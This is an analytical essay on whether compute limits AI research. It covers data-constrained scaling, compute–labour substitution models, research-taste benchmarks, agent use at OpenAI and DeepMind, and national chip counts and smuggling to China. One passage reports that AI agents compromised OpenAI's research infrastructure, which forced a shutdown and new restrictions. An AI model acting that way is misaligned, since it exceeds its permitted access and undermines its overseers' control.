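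The limit depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues set no limit on compute but used only 200 million tokens of data. With the usual settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually increased the error, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models improved again when the researchers raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual level. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, likewise found that strong weight decay removed about 70% of the harm from repeating data.

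Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination, even with unlimited compute. A laboratory with plenty of chips can therefore make up for some missing data. However, the experiments used 200 million tokens, while a large run uses trillions, and the researchers only project that the advantage would last at larger scales.

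### Data that chip counts miss

The same formulas can give a rough value for a licence to use more text. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 843,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. It has 125 billion unique tokens, so it would need sixteen passes over them. Licensing another 375 billion would reduce that to four. By Muennighoff's formula, matching the licensed run without the extra text would take 40 passes, and therefore 2.5 times the compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the additional compute would cost about $2.5 million. If Chai and Xiong are right that so many passes do harm, the laboratory could not make up for the missing text with more compute.

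When text is expensive, the cheapest plan may be to buy less of it and train on it more times. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) gives a scaling law that includes the price of data, and the plan it implies shifts in that direction as the price rises.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes, often by rephrasing existing documents. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, for a model with 2 billion parameters, its method produced the equivalent of 3.4 times as much fresh data as simple repetition did. It is unclear whether such gains last in larger models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that a 1.5-billion-parameter model benefited more from synthetic text than a 300-million-parameter one. Qin and colleagues' formula, however, implies that paraphrasing helps little above 7 billion parameters,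 and neither group tested a model that large.

Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Qin and colleagues leave this compute out of their training totals, and an outsider who looks only at the final run will miss it too. Generating the text means running a finished model, so a laboratory might record the compute as inference.

Agents need examples of work as well as text. Developers build training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score each attempt, and the agent learns from the scores. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between having too little data overall, too little good data, and no data on a particular skill. A laboratory may have plenty of code but few records of how experienced researchers choose experiments. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial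 models as demonstrations.

No published formula converts a missing environment into FLOP. More chips let an agent attempt the same tasks more often, but they do not by themselves supply new tasks. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. Forethought expects data to require more compute in future, because models that outperform the best human experts will have to produce better examples themselves by working longer on each one.

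### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders know most about open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a general knowledge test. Epoch AI derives an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year from this comparison. Researchers can also use public designs and text collections to run experiments like Patel and Han's. For a closed model, outsiders can see benchmark scores and prices but often have only a rough estimate of training compute. They rarely know how much unique text the laboratory had, how often it repeated that text or how much the model learned from another model's output.

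Even with an exact compute figure, we could measure only the combined effect of methods and data. A high score from a small run could come from a better design, better text data or practice on tasks like those in the test. Models can also rank differently on different tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September 2026 but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so a single A would misrepresent at least one of the two comparisons.

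Estimating A from scores also makes some arguments circular. If an analyst gives a laboratory a high A because its model scored well, the resulting effective compute is just the score restated in FLOP, so the analyst cannot use it to explain why the model scored well.

Statements from insiders help a little. Amodei can see Anthropic's private experiments, but outsiders cannot check his guess. Anthropic has published a figure of threefold a year for the later stages of training, but it is an informal estimate given without reasoning. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. A laboratory could reduce that uncertainty by training one model with last year's methods and data and another with this year's, then publishing how much compute each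 needed, in training and in use, to reach the same score.

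## Testing whether compute is what limits research

A laboratory with plenty of usable compute and good methods can train a strong model, but more chips would not necessarily speed up its research. The test is to estimate how much more research output the laboratory would get from 10% more chip-hours, researchers or data, increasing one at a time. The input that adds the most is the binding constraint.

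The same percentage increase in compute and in other inputs usually costs different amounts. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion R&D budget on compute in 2025, so 10% more compute would have cost $0.8 billion and 10% more of everything else $1.1 billion. In theory, a well-run company shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each one buys the same amount of research. If OpenAI had done this, and if doubling every input doubles output, 10% more compute would have added about 4.2% to its research, because compute was 42% of the budget. That figure would be too low if OpenAI wanted more chips at the going price and could not get them.

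Sometimes research is limited by infrastructure rather than chips or staff. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with many more restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI still had its chips and researchers, but 10% more of either would have done little for that work because the company lacked a safe place to run it.

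When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, it moved most of the affected chips to other models within a week. OpenAI treats this as a sign that compute stays valuable even when one use is closed off. The move does show that an extra chip-hour was worth something, but not that it was worth more than spending the same money on staff.

### How far staff can replace chips

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common one is:

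Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

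Set a at 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1. Then keep compute fixed and increase labour tenfold:

- Elasticity 0.5 (r = −1): Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8
- Elasticity 1 (r approaches 0, and the formula becomes √K × √L): Y = √10 ≈ 3.2
- Elasticity 2 (r = 0.5): Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

The table applies the 10% test to the laboratory after that increase.

| Elasticity | Output after tenfold labour | Gain from 10% more compute | Gain from 10% more labour | Highest possible output with compute fixed |
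|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9% | 4.9% | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.4% | 7.6% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, compute is the binding constraint, and the laboratory would gain little from more staff. It would still gain more from hiring if the elasticity were 2.

Small changes in labour reveal very little about the elasticity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made their time about 1.8 times as productive. If the same were true of a whole laboratory's labour, output in the example would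 rise by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, 34% at 1 and 37% at 2, but nobody measures research output precisely enough to distinguish these increases.

AI agents now do some of the work, which makes a tenfold increase in labour less far-fetched than it once was. Because agents run on chips, a laboratory can turn compute into labour. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and 100 researchers, the elasticity is 0.5, and one unit of compute can run agents that do the work of five people. Output starts at 100. Moving 10 units from experiments to agents raises it to 112.5, but moving 30 units raises it only to 109, because too little compute is left for the extra agents' experiments.

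*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running experiments, running AI researchers, and training the next model. Any of the three could run short while the others are plentiful. A shortage in just one can't be identified from a single compute variable K or a total chip count.

### Ten years of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how real laboratories behaved. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could rapidly improve themselves without more chips. They argue that if compute and labour are complements, compute would soon limit what a large increase in AI labour could achieve.

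The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts and job listings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity measures how strongly it responds. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and the company uses 2% more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2.

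The compute version of the model treats every operation alike and gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58. The experiments version assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models. It measures compute as the number of such tests a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest models. Its estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that staff cannot replace experiments at all. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in labour would raise output 4.6 times at an elasticity of 2.58 and would add nothing at zero.

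The two estimates conflict because an operation became much cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold, training a leading model takes a hundred times as many operations, and wages double. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to a researcher's wage. If we measure a company's compute purchases in operations, it bought far more of an input whose price fell, so it seems willing to replace staff with compute. If we measure the same purchases in experiments, it kept paying for an input whose price rose, so it seems unable to do without compute.

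Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways:

| | Compute version | Experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

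They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is the only elasticity in its column below 1. It would make compute and labour weak complements, although with a = 0.5 it caps output at about 300 times its starting level, so the laboratory would be far from that ceiling for years. The row does show that the figure of 2.58 depends heavily on how one prices a chip-hour.

A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They took the training compute of each company's published models and assumed that research used a third as much, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Later estimates put OpenAI's final training runs at about a tenth of its R&D compute spending that year, which implies that other R&D used about nine times as much compute as final training. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio were off by the same factor every year,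 but nobody knows whether it was.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could therefore be "badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, once as a control and once inside the measure of research compute, and the two cancel out. The estimate of −0.10 then reflects only how headcount moved with prices among company-years with similar training compute, and contains no independent information about experiments.

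The same overlap weakens one of their arguments for the experiments version. They argue that if the compute version were right, controlling for training compute should not change that version's estimate, but it does. However, training compute is also part of the quantity being explained, so controlling for it should change the estimate whichever version is right.

The headcounts include sales and product staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume the mix stayed constant, which is hard to believe of OpenAI before and after ChatGPT. Their data are more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on the definition of an experiment than for settling on a single value.

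Theoretical work since then has mostly assumed an elasticity. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements but leaves out experimental compute, and says the model therefore cannot show when a shortage of it would stop progress.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Researchers rarely test ideas at full size. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of the full run, a laboratory that has enough compute for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones instead. Whitfill and Wu include this ratio in the experiments version and show that it doesn't affect the elasticity as long as it stays constant. But if researchers or AI systems get better at predicting large results from small runs, they can run more useful experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms don't help in the same way, because they increase the effective size of the largest models by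 the same proportion.

Choosing experiments well also saves compute. A researcher who can tell that seven of ten planned runs are pointless needs only three-tenths of the compute. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, as a multiplier on compute. It divides research taste into strategic taste, choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, choosing how to do it.

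The counterargument is that some results appear only at scale. For example, a small test would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Small tests can also miss engineering problems, such as the storage fault on Lablup's cluster.

Each argument can be correct for a different stage of the same project. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has enough research compute for nine full-size runs a year. It uses four runs' worth on 4,000 tests at a thousandth of full size, and keeps five runs to check the best ideas before building them into a product. Better judgement could make the small tests far more productive, and more staff could think of better ones, but the laboratory would still check only five ideas a year at full size. If half of the ideas that look good in small tests fail at full size, compute limits the laboratory to two or three confirmed ideas a year, unless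 it can test several together in one run or learn to trust results from intermediate sizes.

### What researchers say they lack

A simpler method is to ask researchers. *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, a 2023 survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that respondents generally put talent ahead of compute. The survey is now dated, since it predates AI agents that do a large part of the coding. It also covered the field broadly, and only a small minority of AI researchers work on the largest models, so even a unanimous answer from the rest would be weak evidence about OpenAI or DeepMind.

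*A big lesson of my China visit*, published by Understanding AI, concludes instead that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. It draws on a ten-day tour of several of China's most prominent AI companies, including Moonshot AI. People at those companies know their own queues and cancelled projects better than any outsider. But they also have a reason to blame a shortage they did not cause, and conversations with them can't establish how much faster their work would have gone with more chips.

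Testimony like this is evidence about the elasticity. In the production function, a laboratory that is short of chips gains more from extra chips than from extra labour only if the elasticity is below 1 or compute has a large weight. Suppose a laboratory has a quarter of a unit of compute and one unit of labour, again with equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more compute raises research output by 7.8%, and 10% more labour raises it by 1.9%. At an elasticity of 2, the gains are 3.3% from compute and 6.6% from labour, because the laboratory can use people to make up for its shortage of chips. If Chinese researchers are right that chips are their main problem, that is some evidence against the compute version's estimate of 2.58. The 2023 survey supports a higher elasticity, since most academics also had few chips and still named talent.

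OpenAI has many more chips than either group, but in September 2026 it still called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. We would expect this if labour and compute are complements and agents are adding labour faster than the company is adding chips. However, a company that wants to raise money for data centres would say the same thing even if compute were not limiting its research.

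### Results per unit of experimental compute

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how much experimental compute good judgement can save. They gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. Each participant had 40 hours of compute on one H100 and up to 120 hours in total. To separate judgement from programming skill, the researchers had the same AI coding agent write and run everyone's code. Participants only described experiments and interpreted the results.

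The score is a compute multiplier. If the human expert needs 40 hours of compute to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt on each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07, so an expert could match its final result with 7% of the compute o1 used.

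In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much experimental compute. For the laboratory with ten times the labour, that would raise output from 1.8 to 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 2, it would raise output only from 4.3 to 5.5, so good judgement helps most when a laboratory is short of compute.

The multiplier of the best models doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A second measure, the quality of the final result after all 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. So models have quickly learned to reach an expert's result with less compute, but their ability to go beyond that result has improved much more slowly. Multiplying a laboratory's chips by the multiplier doesn't account for this slower growth in final quality.

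The last ten of the 40 hours, a quarter of the compute, provide a small test of whether additional compute still helps. Only 21% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5, the weaker researcher, improved their solution after hour 30, compared with 43% of runs by Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1. Better judgement reduced the compute needed for a given result, but it also made the final hours more productive. A laboratory with better AI researchers may therefore want more chips, even though it could get its old results with fewer.

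Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace experiments. When they made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting idly, it used its H100 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more to run. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. The model started predicting results in advance and setting conditions for stopping a run early. If the gain is real, labour directly replaced experimental compute, though the extra labour ran on chips too. The 40-hour budget does not include the compute that models use to think. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which the H100 accounted for no more than $100 if it was charged only while busy, at $2.50 an hour. An expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

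These tasks are easier to measure than most research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and one H100 is enough. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A laboratory with that multiplier couldn't necessarily give up half of its cluster, because running more experiments at once is a poor substitute for learning from each before planning the next.

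Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. The test can't show whether compute limits the discovery of new methods, because 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to discover one.

An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to that question. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the published improvement. More chips would probably not have closed a gap that large. However, Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single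 success, and human teams also spend months on ideas they never publish.

TasteVal also leaves out judgement about which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A laboratory that let such a model choose its projects could waste much of its compute on the wrong questions, even if it ran every experiment efficiently.

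### Research speed at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two companies have published figures from their own laboratories, where researchers have far more than one H100. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 agent-days for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. If an agent-day were as productive as a human day, labour would have grown about fourfold, and output in the production function would have risen by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, depending on the elasticity.

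Agent-days are clearly not that good yet. OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention.

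Uneven ability of this kind makes labour a bottleneck separate from compute. Suppose agents do 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and can't help with the other 40%. The whole job then takes 46% as long, so research goes roughly twice as fast, and the remaining human tasks take up 87% of the time. OpenAI expects the least automatable work to become the main limit. High-level planning was still a very small part of what its agents produced in August.

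The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that the number rose along with agent use, but also that its compute has grown a lot since 2025. If chips per researcher doubled and so did experiments, agents may have contributed nothing to the increase. A laboratory can also run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. A better measure would be useful results per chip-hour, before and after teams adopted agents.

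Google DeepMind concluded in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

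That looks like a laboratory still short of compute but no longer short of code. But if new ideas are getting harder to find, the steady trend could also mean that agents prevented a slowdown. The company's leaders also differ in emphasis. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

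OpenAI has the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, while DeepMind found no significant speed-up. This difference may also come from what each company measures. OpenAI mostly reports activity and completed tasks, while DeepMind's index measures the resulting models. Faster coding should raise OpenAI's figures first, and it may never raise DeepMind's index if researchers then have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Neither company varied agent use or compute while holding the other fixed, so their reports can't separate the effect of agents from that of new compute.

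### A trial inside a laboratory

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to estimate the elasticity. A trial that gave half of a laboratory's teams 10% more chip-hours and compared their output with that of the other teams would almost certainly fail to detect the effect. At an elasticity of 1, the extra compute should raise output by about 5%. If the standard deviation of output between teams is half of the average, the trial would need roughly 1,600 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Doubling the compute should raise output by 41%, and 23 teams in each group would be enough.

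Even that would not reveal the elasticity, because doubling an ordinary team's compute raises its output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% at 2. The difference is large only when labour is abundant, so a laboratory could give some teams double the chips, some a much larger budget for AI agents, and some both. If the agents multiplied a team's labour by ten, doubling its chips would raise output by 83% at an elasticity of 0.5 but only 21% at 2.

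Such a trial would be expensive, since the extra chips would have to come from other projects or new rentals, and someone would have to score the results without knowing which teams had the extra chips. It would also need to run long enough for ideas to reach a full-size test. A three-month trial with small experiments would probably make compute look less important than it is.

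## Comparing countries

Governments and analysts compare national totals because nobody could run such a trial on a whole country. They use "a country's compute" to mean any of four quantities: the chips located there, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies and researchers can use, and the chips made there.

One cluster can count toward different countries depending on the measure. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. Its chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership if Oracle owns them, and Chinese by use. The chips' country of origin is also ambiguous, because American companies design most leading chips but factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia's summary of Epoch AI's trade data.

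*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds the same split across the whole industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland itself hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but Vietnam hosts four, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. Having a headquarters or a factory in its country does not by itself give a government control.

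Counting AI compute by location or by owner gives similar totals for the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and Chinese production data, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The five big American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share includes their chips abroad but excludes other American owners such as SpaceX, so American companies probably own somewhat more compute than is located in the United States.

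SunMedia reports that China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of operations. The average chip in China therefore does about half as much arithmetic as the average chip elsewhere.

### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk's April 2026 supply count is the sum of four groups of chips. The table's last column replaces ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with a later one from Epoch AI. All figures are in H100e.

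| | ChinaTalk's median | 90% interval | With Epoch AI's smuggling median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 660,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 904,000 |
| *Located in China* | *1.82 million* | | *2.02 million* |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,026,000 |
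| *Usable from China* | *2.84 million* | *1.8–4.8 million* | *3.05 million* |

Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, China hosted about 9%, used 14% and made 5%. Its companies own most of the chips in the country and an unknown number abroad.

The interval for the total runs from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends, which is correct only if all four errors go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

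More is known about legal imports than about the other three, because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the 460,000 consists of H20s, whose value for inference is understated when measured in H100e.

Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Nine other companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, sold roughly 1.2 million chips in total, but those chips average only a sixth of an H100 each.

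Some chips counted as domestic contain foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. ChinaTalk's total includes 499,000 H100e of 910Cs. If all of them contain foreign processors, at most about 405,000 H100e of the total came from Chinese factories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the processors Huawei illicitly obtained from TSMC are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's count of all Huawei chips, perhaps because Huawei had not yet built all of the processors into finished products.

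### How much the second estimate adds

A companion article by ChinaTalk estimates China's compute needs from demand. It adds up the compute used by China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance, and concludes that they would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Servers need spare capacity for peak hours, so the article divides by 55% to get 431,000. For training, it takes the published chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, adds 50% for likely underreporting, and scales up to all Chinese developers, which gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip runs four months a year at 80% utilisation, China needs another 128,000 H100e.

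The two parts add up to about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This is almost exactly the supply figure, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. But with 10% in use the answer would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. Near the central value, each percentage point moves the total by about 140,000 H100e. (The article's figure of 186,000 is an average over the whole range.)

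The two estimates match so closely mostly by luck. If both methods are unbiased and both ranges are 90% intervals, the estimates would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in eleven. If they were fully independent, combining them would narrow the range modestly, from 1.8–4.8 million to about 2–4 million.

Even that is optimistic, because the 20% came from conversations and from ranges that other people had proposed, and some of those people may have had a chip count in mind. The 20% is also very low. Epoch AI thinks 60–80% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running. At those rates, a minimum of 558,000 H100e in service would imply a stock of only 700,000 to 930,000.

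Counting rented chips widens the gap between estimated supply and demand. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,026,000 H100e for remote access is nearly twice the estimated demand, even without the 1.8 million H100e in China. Either the demand estimate omits a lot of work, the supply count is too high, or a large share of China's chips sits idle. The demand estimate could be missing a lot. Its figure for business use assumes 40% of American demand, and its author is least confident in the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

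### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, most of them in two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected cases. Its median guess is that a quarter of the trade is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

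At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives about 700,000 H100e. A weighted blend of the two estimates has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two methods are not fully independent, since some of the same cases appear in both. The seller method also borrows from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk started from the same study. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

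Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e, but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips in 2025. Using Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e instead raises the total compute located in China by 11% and the total usable from China by 7%. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips would provide more than half of the compute located in China.

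Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on sellers or prosecutors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the cases Epoch AI collected, smuggled hardware was worth about $18,000 to $23,000 per H100e. If all of the $3.2 billion difference was smuggled AI hardware, this route carried roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e. That makes totals near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval harder to believe, though some of the difference could be ordinary servers or bookkeeping.

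### Chips that two countries count

The remote-access figure has the least evidence behind it. ChinaTalk added ranges for clusters that Chinese companies have arranged in Southeast Asia, used tender documents and press reports for other regions, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

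Each of these chips also appears in another country's total by location. An analyst who lists Malaysia's chips by location and China's by use will count the Johor cluster twice. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips count as smuggled if they went to China, and as remote access if Chinese customers are renting them somewhere in Malaysia.

The choice of definition also changes the size of the American lead.

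| | United States to China |
|---|---|
| New compute since 2022, by location | 7 to 1 |
| Located in the US, against ChinaTalk's count for chips in China | 8 to 1 |
| Located in the US, against everything usable from China | 5 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 26 to 1 |

The second and third rows assume that the United States held 75% of the 20 million H100e, Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The third row is a poor comparison because any chips that Chinese firms rent in American data centres count towards both countries' totals. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at roughly seven times, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine. Different definitions and dates could easily explain a gap of that size.

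ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over that distance. A reader disputes this in a comment on the article, with good reason. Chips exchange data constantly during training, but they can all be in the same building in Johor while the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. For a model trained on public text, the remote chips may be among the best that Chinese researchers have.

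### China's official total

China's government publishes a national figure of its own. At the end of 2025, the country's "intelligent computing" capacity was 1.59 million PFLOPS at 16 bits, according to the Xinhua article *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, slightly more than an H100's 16-bit peak. The same number would mean something very different in another format:

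- At 8 bits, it would equal about 800,000 H100s.
- At 16 bits, it equals about 1.6 million.
- At ordinary 32-bit precision, where an H100 manages only about 67 trillion operations per second, it would equal 24 million, more than the whole world had.

The number format matters because the Chinese government has used more than one. Hanso (2025) describes an earlier national target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, stated at 32 bits. The 1,590 EFLOPS figure is more than five times as large, but it is stated at 16 bits. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, so if all the capacity were H100s, it would amount to only about 108 EFLOPS at 32 bits, roughly a third of the target.

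If the official figure refers to 16-bit computation, it is 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips located in China and 18% above ChinaTalk's count without smuggled chips. Owners not declaring smuggled chips could explain why it is below the full count. It might be above the lower count because it includes older chips that ChinaTalk left out, or because it uses peak speeds for sparse computation. The official figure supports the general size of ChinaTalk's estimate but can't be used to determine how many chips were smuggled.

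China's official total for computing power has grown quickly. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, gives 1,880 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, which is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s and is 177% higher than a year earlier.

### Huawei's chips on paper and in use

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. It comes in two versions. The 950PR has cheap memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, so it suits reading prompts. The 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than an H100, which makes it better at writing answers.

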